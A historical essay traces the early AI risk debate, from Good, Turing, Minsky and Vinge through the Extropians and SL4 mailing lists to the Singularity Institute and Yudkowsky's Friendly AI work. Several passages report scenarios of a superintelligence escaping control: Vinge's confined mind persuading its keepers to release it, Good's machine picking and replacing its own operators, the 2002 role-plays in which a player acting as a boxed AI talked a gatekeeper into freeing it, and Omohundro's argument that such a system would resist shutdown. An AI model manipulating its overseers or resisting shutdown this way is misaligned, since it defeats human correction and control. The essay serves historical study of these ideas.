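# How the AI risk debate began: the mailing lists and blogs around 2006, and the path to the mainstream

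## Early warnings about superintelligence and the Extropians mailing list, to 1999

The AI risk debate is about whether superintelligences, machines that far surpass the best human minds in nearly every field, could escape human control and cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size. Writers on the subject call this danger an existential risk, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk that would end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By 2026 researchers, company heads and governments were arguing about it in public. Most of their arguments are much older than the AI companies. A few hundred people worked them out on email lists and blogs in the 1990s and 2000s, when no superintelligence existed and there was little prospect of one.

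Between 1951 and 1993, a handful of mathematicians and computer scientists said that machines might become more intelligent than humans, and one of them explained how this could happen quickly.

### The intelligence explosion

In December 1958 Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Most of the lecture, which IBM printed as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, dealt with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. At the end he discussed what would happen if the research succeeded. He said a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, people would hand over every problem of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need a job. Whether this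 led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so he said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also argued that an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many superb ones. Later writers called this a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to overwhelming machine ability that is too fast for anyone else to respond. Good wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because partial successes there would slow the transition and give people time to adapt.

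Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine, now called a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could presumably do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes this passage but leaves out the condition about control.

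Much of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, since a machine that beats everyone at everything must also beat everyone at designing machines. But the definition doesn't determine how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build, and it doesn't show how to build the first one. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had told British television viewers in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man when people could make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good took the remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

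Good opened his paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had valued the work of John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more, and Good thought the machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000, probably as a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

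Turing (1951) had reached the conclusion earlier, but without the mechanism that Good later supplied. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, he thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research in the United States, wrote an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He argued that giving a servant a goal and letting it choose the means is risky, and that the risk grows with the range of means available. He thought people make this worse by assuming that they know what they want and only have trouble saying it, when their goals are themselves muddled. Good had wanted machines to have the aim of serving human beings, but Minsky's point was that nobody knew how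 to specify that aim. Minsky thought the greatest danger would come from programs designed to increase their own power, because a slight carelessness in the design might be enough for such a program to put its own goals ahead of people's.

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted the danger but saw very little choice except to keep developing intelligent machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with humans, and so threatened human existence. But he argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would sooner or later threaten it too, and that a bigger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving.

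Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University as well as a novelist. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the singularity, the point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. The word came from physics and mathematics, where it means a point where a smooth model breaks down, and John von Neumann had applied it to technical progress in the 1950s. Vinge also argued against locking such a machine up. If you were confined to a house by keepers who thought a million times more slowly than you, a year of your thought would pass in about half a minute of theirs. Given a few years of your own time, he thought, you could surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would lead them to let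 you out.

### Why nothing came of the warnings

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of these early ideas, quotes Good in 1970 hoping that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and proposing an association for the purpose (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good had also considered the obvious safeguard of having people control the power switch. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. People therefore had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

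Nobody founded the association. One reason was probably that the warnings appeared on the last page of a lecture about neural networks, in a radio talk, and in the back of a science fiction book. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and twenty years later Minsky was still making it in a science fiction book. Besides, several of the people who gave the warnings wanted the machines, and a warning gives readers little to do if it also recommends going ahead, faster if possible.

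There was also no artificial brain to work on. Good had guessed in 1958 that a really useful one would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, but none had appeared by the late 1980s, the end of that range. The idea of an intelligence explosion had attracted little criticism either. Muehlhauser compiled his timeline while running the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the subject. When a reader objected that he had left out the sceptics, he asked for any criticism of the idea from before 1993, and the replies named none. Bowden's joke on television came close, but for the most part too few people had read about the idea for it to have opponents.

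### How an email list worked

The scattered readers of Good and Vinge had nowhere to meet until around 1990, when email discussion lists gave them a place. Any subscriber to such a list can write to one shared address, and a program sends a copy to all the others. To reply, a subscriber keeps the subject line, puts "Re:" in front of it and quotes the disputed sentences with a ">" before each line, so the messages form a thread that a latecomer can follow from the start. Other software turns the messages into web pages sorted by date and subject. Because of those archives, anyone can still read much of what the early participants wrote to each other.

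Members of the Extropians mailing list agreed to keep its early messages private. Muehlhauser thought it nearly impossible to publish them now, since everyone involved would have to consent. He said the private period ended in 1998. When Wei Dai, who had been on the list, pointed out that the public archive went back to 1996, Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

Mailing lists suited people who shared an uncommon interest but had no common employer and lived on different continents. They cost almost nothing to use. A teenager could argue with a professional economist without going through an editor or referee, and neither had to wait a year to see a reply in print. The quality was uneven. Bostrom, who took part in many of these lists, described it as "varied (putting it mildly)", but he also thought the best conversations were well ahead of anything in books or journals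 on the implications of future technology. As a participant he was not a neutral judge, but the journals had published very little on superintelligence.

### The Extropians

Most of this happened on the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. The list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow had started in 1988 and named for their metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, which ran conferences, though Bostrom considers the mailing list more important than any of them. More had moved to California from Britain and changed his name from Max O'Connor as a constant reminder to keep improving.

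The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hold that humanity should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Max More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. He based his own version on the principles of boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order, the libertarian idea that good order grows out of free individual choices without anyone directing it, set the political tone of the list. He later replaced it with "open society", a principle that opposes authoritarian control without committing anyone to the free market.

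Besides superintelligence, members argued about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them), molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). A superintelligence could presumably invent the nanotechnology to revive the frozen and cure ageing, so Extropians saw it first of all as a way to get what they already wanted, an attraction missing from Good's and Minsky's warnings.

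Several subscribers matter to the later history. Robin Hanson, who joined when the list began, had studied physics and worked on artificial intelligence for Lockheed and NASA before he turned to economics. Hal Finney wrote encryption software. Wei Dai was a computer engineer interested in digital money. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Bostrom, also Swedish and then studying philosophy and physics, found the list in 1995 and learned there about uploading and cryonics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager with no formal education beyond school, had read a passage by Vinge on the singularity and immediately decided to spend his life on it. His essay "Staring into the Singularity" made him known on the list in 1996, when he was 17.

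The list's members prized blunt speech. In 1996, in a thread about offensive ways of putting things, Bostrom sent a racist message asserting that Black people are less intelligent than white people and containing a racial slur. He published the message himself in January 2023, in a statement on his website, after hearing that somebody was searching the old archives for embarrassing material. He called the message disgusting, repudiated it, and said that it did not represent his views then or now. He also noted that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He took no position on whether genes play any part in differences between groups, saying that the subject was outside his expertise, and critics faulted the apology for this.

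### The 1998 exchange on Vinge's singularity

By the late 1990s, "the singularity" was a regular topic on the list. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about it ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To focus the discussion, he invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's claims, asked Vinge to respond, and then opened the subject to the whole list for two weeks in September.

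The invitations went well beyond the mailing list, to people including Good, forty years after his IBM lecture, Minsky, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. None of these established researchers wrote a comment, which left the question mostly to enthusiasts. The thirteen people who did comment included three science fiction writers (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick), the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, and list regulars such as More, Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky.

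Hanson, one of those enthusiasts, challenged the central step in Good's argument. A simple calculation illustrates his concern. Suppose that a machine repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, that each step takes the same amount of work, and that the machine works faster in proportion to its intelligence. If the first step takes a week, the second takes 1/1.01 of a week, the third 1/1.01², and so on. The series 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … adds up to 101. The machine would therefore make infinitely many improvements, and its intelligence would grow without limit, within 101 weeks, or just under two years.

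Hanson doubted that every step would take the same work, because people pick the easy improvements first. If each step is also 1% harder than the one before, the extra intelligence only cancels the extra difficulty, every step takes a week, and the explosion becomes steady compound growth. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down. He cited average IQ scores, which had climbed for most of a century without speeding up, and computers, which had made chip designers far more capable without making chips improve any faster, because the design problems had grown as well. All his examples concern people with better tools or schooling, though. Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrites its own code, so that each improvement changes the process that produces the next, and nobody had any data about such a program.

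More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he objected that a superintelligence would still need money, cooperation and experimental results, and would mostly have to move at the pace of slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress spread over years or decades. Sandberg asked whether a single technology could ever give its first owner power over everyone else. Nuclear weapons had not done so for the United States. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and stop every rival, and willing to do so despite desperate counterattacks. Sandberg thought AI was unlikely to develop in such isolation from competitors.

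Bostrom argued against the claim that nobody can know anything about life after the singularity. If people believed that, he pointed out, they would have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought that one could predict a good deal from the values of the first superintelligence, since it would have the power to remake the world to suit them. Those values would come from its makers, and intelligence alone would not improve them. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. In his view, a superintelligence could end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, a possibility he gave only a sentence or two in 1998.

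In his comment, Yudkowsky warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and that he did not know whether superintelligences upgrade the species that create them or take them apart for spare atoms. His T-shirts had "Singularity 2005" on them, which he described as a target date. He argued for calm about the outcome because, if there are truths about right and wrong, a far more intelligent mind is more likely to find them and act on them. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that discovered its own existence to be bad would stop, and one that exterminated people would have reasons so compelling that its victims would agree with them if they were clever enough. He also concluded that programmers should never impose goals on an AI, such as serving humans, because the machine could twist the meaning of "serve" or "humans". He conceded that if morality has no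 such objective basis, he "could be suicidally wrong".

The weakness in Yudkowsky's argument was that it relied on intelligence to bring good values with it, and Bostrom had just used the example of the park benches to explain why it need not. Yet neither man ended up worried, because Bostrom trusted the machine's makers to get its values right and Yudkowsky trusted the machine to do so itself.

Vinge sounded the most uneasy of the participants. He wrote in his replies that the transition would probably be very fast, that a slow one would be "ever so much safer", and that he hoped for a slow one. The worst case he could think of was a sudden takeoff during an arms race, with two states each convinced that whoever reached superintelligence first would win, spying on each other and taking larger and larger risks in the final hours. He thought that might be a real extinction event. Yudkowsky's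 essay stirred him, which made him distrust his own reaction. He noticed that the essay joined "this is good" to "this is inevitable", a pairing he had seen in many successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true.

When Vinge talked to people elsewhere, they usually objected that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Hardly anyone in this audience did, and Vinge ended up making the sceptics' case himself. He suggested that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every attempt at a really large system would then collapse, and people in 2050 would say that the failure had been obvious all along. He would bet on that disappointing future if engineers went on specifying every detail of their systems, but thought the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods to get the performance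 they wanted.

The open discussion produced less agreement. Finney (1998) set out the popular analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, then questioned it. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson reported that Vinge had mostly satisfied him by explaining that "unknowable" meant only "qualitatively less understandable". This mattered because planning would be pointless if the future were literally unknowable. But Hanson also wrote that although lots of people expected big, fast change, few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, and many preferred to talk about a singularity of their own. Yudkowsky, for example, replied that he was asking about Earth's singularity, while Hanson might be asking about Vinge's.

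None of the thirteen commentators argued that people should refrain from building a superintelligence, and some looked forward to becoming one. Brin thought a singularity was likely and the alternative "too awful to accept", because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and he thought only a rapid growth in wisdom could save anyone from them. Broderick looked forward to endless life and had little patience with people who did not want it. Thirteen volunteers are a poor sample of the mailing list, but they included many of its leading voices. They disagreed about how fast the singularity would come and how strange it would be. Most of them either passed over the question of whether it would be good for people or said that it would be.

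### A respectable association and an impatient list

Early in 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of every political persuasion. By Bostrom's account, they wanted a more mature and academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in its earlier gatherings. They started by producing a short declaration of principles and a long set of questions and answers, which Bostrom drafted and more than fifty people commented on. More and Sandberg both contributed, so the association was not a break with the Extropians. It also published a scholarly online journal, and by 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Its main effect on the argument about AI was that ideas from the list could now appear in a form that a university philosopher might cite.

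Yudkowsky had a different criticism of the Extropians, that they never did anything. On 5 April 1999 he told them he was starting his own list. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), praised the old list, which he described at its height as a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he repeated three complaints: there was too little talk of what to do now, nobody present had the resources to do it, and there were too many poor posts.

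The new list was for people who meant to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky approved each subscriber himself. He wanted AI researchers, science fiction authors and above all rich people, because he thought the movement was "oversupplied with brains relative to money". He said he would relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire who was even slightly interested. In a follow-up message, *Singularitarians policy* (1999), he wrote that members who never posted were welcome as long as they were working towards the singularity or wanted to help those who were. People who were only curious would have to rely on a weekly summary, which he was thinking of sending to the Extropians.

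His rules were an attempt to repair a mailing list through its design. Every kind of message, such as a business proposal, a request for web space or a vote, had its own subject-line tag so that busy readers could filter out what they didn't want. An author could answer one response to an article, and then the exchange had to stop. One tag was for objections that an earlier message contained an error of reasoning, and whoever used it was supposed to name the fallacy if it had a name. He treated messages as semi-confidential unless their authors marked them public. The following year he tried again with SL4, a list he opened for discussing superintelligence.

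The charter also banned certain subjects, including philosophy, ethics and morality, and whether a given future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wanted to argue about those should take it to the Extropians.

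## The SL4 mailing list and the Singularity Institute, 2000–2006

SL4's first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which draws on the list's archive. On 2 April 2000 a subscriber called Greg A replied to a message that someone else had sent to the list on 12 March, so the date of "around 2001" given for the list's creation on the history page of LessWrong, a blog Yudkowsky started in 2009, is too late.

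The March message was a copy of that day's *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy was about to argue in *Wired* magazine that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. He most feared things that copy themselves, because nobody could recall them once released and a single malicious person might be able to make them. When the reporter asked how he would prevent this, Joy had no real answer. Greg A, who ran a small software company, replied to the list with what he considered an answer. He proposed that people extend their control of the universe through successive waves of automation, using the kind of technology his company was developing, and restrain the growth just enough to keep their "essential humanity".

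A warning of extinction reached SL4 within five weeks of the list's opening, and at least one subscriber treated it as a reason to build more. Yudkowsky also wanted to build as soon as possible, but over the next three years he came to think that the machine he had in mind would probably kill everyone unless its designers solved a problem he had earlier dismissed.

### The name and the rules

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". The writer Alvin Toffler had used "future shock" for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly, and Yudkowsky turned the idea into a scale. Level zero is the technology most people already live with. Level one includes virtual reality, level two interstellar travel and very long lives, and level three nanotechnology and machines as intelligent as humans. Level four includes superintelligence and the singularity.

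In October 2000 Yudkowsky explained that the scale measured which ideas no longer shocked a person, correcting somebody who thought it measured how many strange ideas the person had heard of. Somebody at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them.

The name therefore worked as an entry requirement. Subscribers were supposed to have got over their amazement at superintelligence before they joined, so that they could discuss the details. For the list's first live chat, held on a server lent by the Extropy Institute, Yudkowsky (2002) warned newcomers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. The list was for advanced topics rather than "rehashing the basics", and he might moderate the chat as well as the email.

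The appeal of this is clear to anyone who has watched an online group answer the same beginner's question every week. The drawback was that some of the basics, such as whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all, were what an outside critic would want to dispute, and the moderator decided when a challenge to them had become a rehash.

### An institute to create the singularity

On 1 January 2000, before SL4 opened, Yudkowsky sent three mailing lists a programme for the people he was trying to recruit. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out the technology and work needed to reach a smarter-than-human intelligence. The method was a "seed AI", a program that understands and rewrites its own code. It would improve itself until it reached the point "where it can decide what to do next".

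Yudkowsky's target date for the Singularity was 2010, five years later than the one on his T-shirts. The contents list he sent out with *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000) reads much like a business plan, with sections on open-source programming, fundraising, opportunities for profit and a nonprofit to be called the Singularity Institute. The section on getting around other people's patents was more than twice as long as the one on "Transcendence". *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), published the same day, defined a Singularitarian as "a friend of the Singularity".

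The nonprofit followed within seven months. On 18 May Yudkowsky (2000), then 20, announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, writing that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" and asking readers to tell their friends. He hoped to print the document in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology and tried to prepare people for it. There he talked with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later married Atkins, about starting an organisation. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, the date given in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

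The institute, now called MIRI, says on its website that the founders' goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". One of its later directors described the plan they discussed that May as an organisation for AI safety, but the early documents support the website's account. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky sent an announcement to the Foresight Institute's news site. The announcement gave the institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the first seed AI.

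These documents did mention safety. The announcement listed "Friendly AI" among the subjects the institute analysed, and said the institute was beginning to "evangelize" the idea to other AI projects. On its tax form for 2000, the institute gave its main purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it kept that wording until 2006. But the people at the institute intended to build a superintelligence themselves, and friendliness was a feature they meant it to have.

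The institute was nowhere near building an AI. In July 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language meant for writing AI, but cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract such people. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, a year before the investor Peter Thiel gave it his first $100,000.

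### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By his own later account, Yudkowsky as a boy heard adults say that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought they were in denial, because he had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking, and nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that much greater intelligence had to mean much better morals.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for this that he considered formal. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he later described it as a way of always assuming that life has meaning. Suppose there is some chance, *p*, that moral truths exist and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and act on them. If they exist, a superintelligence will do good, and people should want one soon. If they don't, nothing is better or worse than anything else, so it doesn't matter what the machine does, even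 if it kills everybody. The expected value of building the machine is then *p* times something very large, plus (1 − *p*) times zero, so building it comes out ahead however small *p* is.

This reasoning was why Yudkowsky had recommended calm in Hanson's 1998 discussion. It also explains why he could say there that he might be "suicidally wrong" and still carry on, since he assumed that if he was wrong, nothing had any value.

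In 2008 he described the mistake as treating "right" as a synonym for "an argument that would compel any mind". The bet has two cases and leaves out a third, in which everyone's death is bad in the ordinary sense that people care about, but no argument would make every possible mind care. A machine built to make park benches, to use Bostrom's example, could then understand human morality perfectly and go on making benches. The second term would then be an enormous loss instead of zero, and the conclusion would depend on how likely that loss is.

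Yudkowsky saw this only gradually. In March 2000 he was still reasoning from what a superintelligence would be too clever to do. In an argument with a list member who called himself den Otter, he apologised for using the word "stupid" so often and said he had meant it technically, to describe reasoning too poor for a mind of the level under discussion. His example was a mind that pursues a subgoal in a way that damages the larger goal it was supposed to serve. He wrote that even simple planning programs of the time could avoid that, so a superintelligence certainly would. He was probably right, but this shows only that a clever machine will be good at achieving its goals. It leaves open what those goals are, so den Otter's worry about a superintelligence could still stand.

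In September 2000, Yudkowsky declared large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete, after the institute had been founded and his AI strategy had changed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated an AI's benevolence as an open question and described design features meant to make an AI benevolent. In the 1998 discussion, he had said that programmers should never give an AI goals.

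He still didn't say he had been wrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in 2001 he had been fighting "a rearguard action against the truth". Each time he met a problem, he admitted that the bad outcome was a little more likely, repaired his strategy, and found a new justification for the same plan. By his account, he gave up the old belief when he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Evolution is one, and it produced eyes and wings without wanting anything or having any morals. Once he thought of a superintelligence as a very powerful process of this kind, he had no reason to expect it to check whether its target was good.

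Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, date the whole change to roughly 2000–2003, with the last and largest step in 2003, and MIRI's website gives the same years. These dates come from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that "memory fades". A reader who had followed his work at the time thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than he said, and remembered feeling "intense relief" when he first published on friendliness. Documents from 2000 and 2001 support the first half of this account, but the date of the final break rests mainly on his word.

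The change had less effect on the institute's plans than one might expect. In April 2004, after the final break, the institute still described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", as quoted in the blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004). Yudkowsky had decided that a machine would probably kill everyone, but he and his colleagues did not campaign against building one. They assumed that someone would build it sooner or later, so they wanted the first one to come from people who had solved the problem of its goals. MIRI did not call for a halt to AI development until long afterwards.

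No one had run an experiment that could have settled the matter either, since there was no machine to experiment on. Yudkowsky changed his mind because he found a flaw in his own argument about moral truth, and readers who had never accepted that argument would learn little from his rejection of it. Minsky had made much the same point about goals in 1984 without going through that argument. But rejecting it gave Yudkowsky an answer to other enthusiasts who expected a superintelligence to be good because it was clever. He knew their case well, having been its most confident advocate, and he could now try his answer on the members of his mailing list.

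### Who was on the list

SL4's subscribers had varied backgrounds. Ben Goertzel ran companies that were trying to build a general AI, so he had a professional stake in arguments about whether doing so was dangerous. Bill Hibbard wrote software at the University of Wisconsin for displaying scientific data. Wei Dai, the computer engineer from the Extropians list, had several long exchanges with Yudkowsky. Michael Anissimov volunteered for the institute until it made him its advocacy director in April 2004. Richard Loosemore was a cognitive scientist who also worked on AI. At least one regular reader in 2006 was 16 years old and could not follow all the technical details. In 2002 people on the list also used role-plays to test Vinge's old point about locking a machine up, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked a volunteer gatekeeper into releasing him.

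The archive's message numbers give a rough idea of how busy the list was. They run from 14544 in April 2006 to 15819 on 26 August, which is 1,275 messages in four to five months, or about nine to eleven a day. One person could have read them all. The numbers can't be used to estimate traffic in the list's earliest months, because Greg A's message of April 2000 is numbered 21261, so whoever kept the archive must have added the first messages later.

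Ten messages a day was a fair amount of writing for a subject with almost no academic literature, but it depended on a few people, above all Yudkowsky. By LessWrong's account, he was often annoyed and disappointed that others on SL4 could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. When that failed, he went largely quiet and worked on his research, though he was posting in August 2006.

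### The quarrel with Richard Loosemore

That month the list was discussing whether people like the inventor Ray Kurzweil could put sensible probabilities on future events. Yudkowsky posted part of his chapter on the errors people make when judging global risks, written for a book Bostrom was editing. It described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told students that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about social justice at university. Then they asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. But the second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. It matters for forecasts because a detailed story about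 the future can sound more likely than a vague one even when it is less likely.

Loosemore thought the students had been more sensible than this. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he argued that in everyday conversation people fill in what a question leaves out. Offered "bank teller and feminist" next to plain "bank teller", they take the plain one to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which makes their answer reasonable. He said this was only a possible explanation and needed testing.

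Loosemore also argued more broadly that researchers who believe thought is, or should be, the calculation of probabilities will see every departure from the rules of probability as a defect. They may then miss what the human mind is doing instead, which could be more powerful and could be just what an AI needs. This was a serious challenge to the Singularity Institute's whole approach, and he later made it more specific. He thought that an AI driven by a single mathematical measure of success would probably be too unstable ever to reach human intelligence, and that a different kind of motivation might be extremely stable and therefore safe.

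On 25 August Yudkowsky replied that Loosemore's explanation was old and that experimenters had repeatedly refuted it. He had the stronger argument on this narrow point. Tversky and Kahneman had tested almost exactly the wording that Loosemore said would remove the ambiguity, in which Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and a majority still made the error.

A second experiment does not depend on conversation. A die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled repeatedly, and people bet on which sequence will turn up. One option is RGRRR, and another is GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a G in front. The shorter one is the better bet, because it turns up whenever the longer one does. Most people choose the longer one, because its mix of colours looks more like the die. Loosemore told the list that he had forgotten the trick, tried the problem in a hurry, and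 got it wrong by looking at the proportions of red and green. Yudkowsky replied that this was both the textbook result and the textbook explanation for it.

Yudkowsky also wrote that Loosemore had apparently never heard of the field he was criticising. Loosemore had listed several psychologists who he said shared his doubts, some of whom he had worked with or known for years. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, found no papers that he counted as part of the field, and concluded that Loosemore did not know which field they were discussing. Two names were weak evidence for that, especially as the list also included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who both study human judgement. Yudkowsky said he would not accuse Loosemore of bluffing, only of being "rather ignorant and rather unaware of it", and told him to read the manual.

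The next evening Loosemore reposted his side of the argument in at least nine parts. Within days Yudkowsky had accused him of dishonesty, banned him from SL4 and told the other members to drop the subject.

The two sides never agreed about why Yudkowsky banned Loosemore. Loosemore said that he had offered to accept the verdict of an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could propose, and that Yudkowsky banned him only after that. He also said that derogatory remarks had been building up since he first raised his technical objections in 2005. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Loosemore had misrepresented what he knew, and some of them thought it absurd to ask for a referee in an argument that evidence ought to settle. Others who had read the exchange thought Yudkowsky was basically correct about the psychology but that a ban was out of proportion. One of them recalled another member who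 had misunderstood the same mathematical theorem on the list for years without being banned.

That last example counts against Loosemore's 2012 charge that the institute's circle was "cult-like" and ruthlessly suppressed dissent. SL4 tolerated a good deal of disagreement, and Yudkowsky had answered Loosemore at length before banning him. But Yudkowsky owned the list and was judging a quarrel he was part of, and no editor or second moderator could overrule him. Loosemore's question about how an AI's motives should work got lost in an argument about his credentials.

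A subscriber at the time recalled that traffic fell for months after the affair, and he thought this was probably because it had disgusted most of the participants. Goertzel set up his own list, and many of them moved there.

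## The first proposals for a safe superintelligence, 2001–2004

In September 2000 Yudkowsky interrupted his work on *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he thought would be a small paper on Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed so that its goals stay good for people as it improves itself. Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that a first version was circulating and was more than twice as long as the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The finished book, *Creating Friendly AI*, came out on 15 June 2001. Bostrom was writing about the same danger for a more academic audience, and by 2004 the two men had written the four texts that people on SL4 mostly argued from.

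### Planning for the worst case

*Creating Friendly AI* was about how to give good goals to a seed AI, the self-rewriting program Yudkowsky had proposed the year before. He thought the most likely outcome was a hard takeoff, in which the AI would gain its own nanotechnology and almost unlimited physical power within weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky also thought this was worth planning for even if it was unlikely. To be cautious, someone forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer assumes ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. An AI that stayed friendly with unlimited power could presumably run a city's traffic lights, but one that was safe running traffic lights might not be safe with unlimited power. The programmers therefore had to assume that nobody could shut the AI down, and ensure that the first version contained no mistake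 they couldn't recover from. Since they were nearly certain to make mistakes, he wanted an AI that would help find and correct them.

### Goals and subgoals

The design distinguished between a supergoal, which the AI values for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it values only as a means. Most people open the car door to get into the car, get into the car to drive to work, and drive to work to earn money. Each step gets its value from the next, in proportion to the chance that it leads there. If an outcome is worth 100 points and an action has an 83% chance of causing it, the action is worth 83. If the AI learns that the action doesn't work, it no longer gives the action any value.

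Friendliness was to be the only supergoal. The AI would improve its own code, for example, only because a smarter Friendly AI could help people more. An improvement that harmed people would have no value to it, so friendliness would never have to compete with ambition or curiosity.

People who heard this usually objected that the machine would come to want things for itself. Yudkowsky replied that animals evolved to be selfish because selfish ones left more descendants, and that selfishness would not appear in a program unless somebody put it there. He accepted that survival and influence are useful for almost any goal, but he expected them to remain means to friendliness and so saw no great problem. That is reasonable if the supergoal is right, but a machine with the wrong supergoal will try to survive in order to pursue it, which is roughly why Omohundro (2008) later argued that such a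 system would resist being turned off.

### Why not use Asimov's laws?

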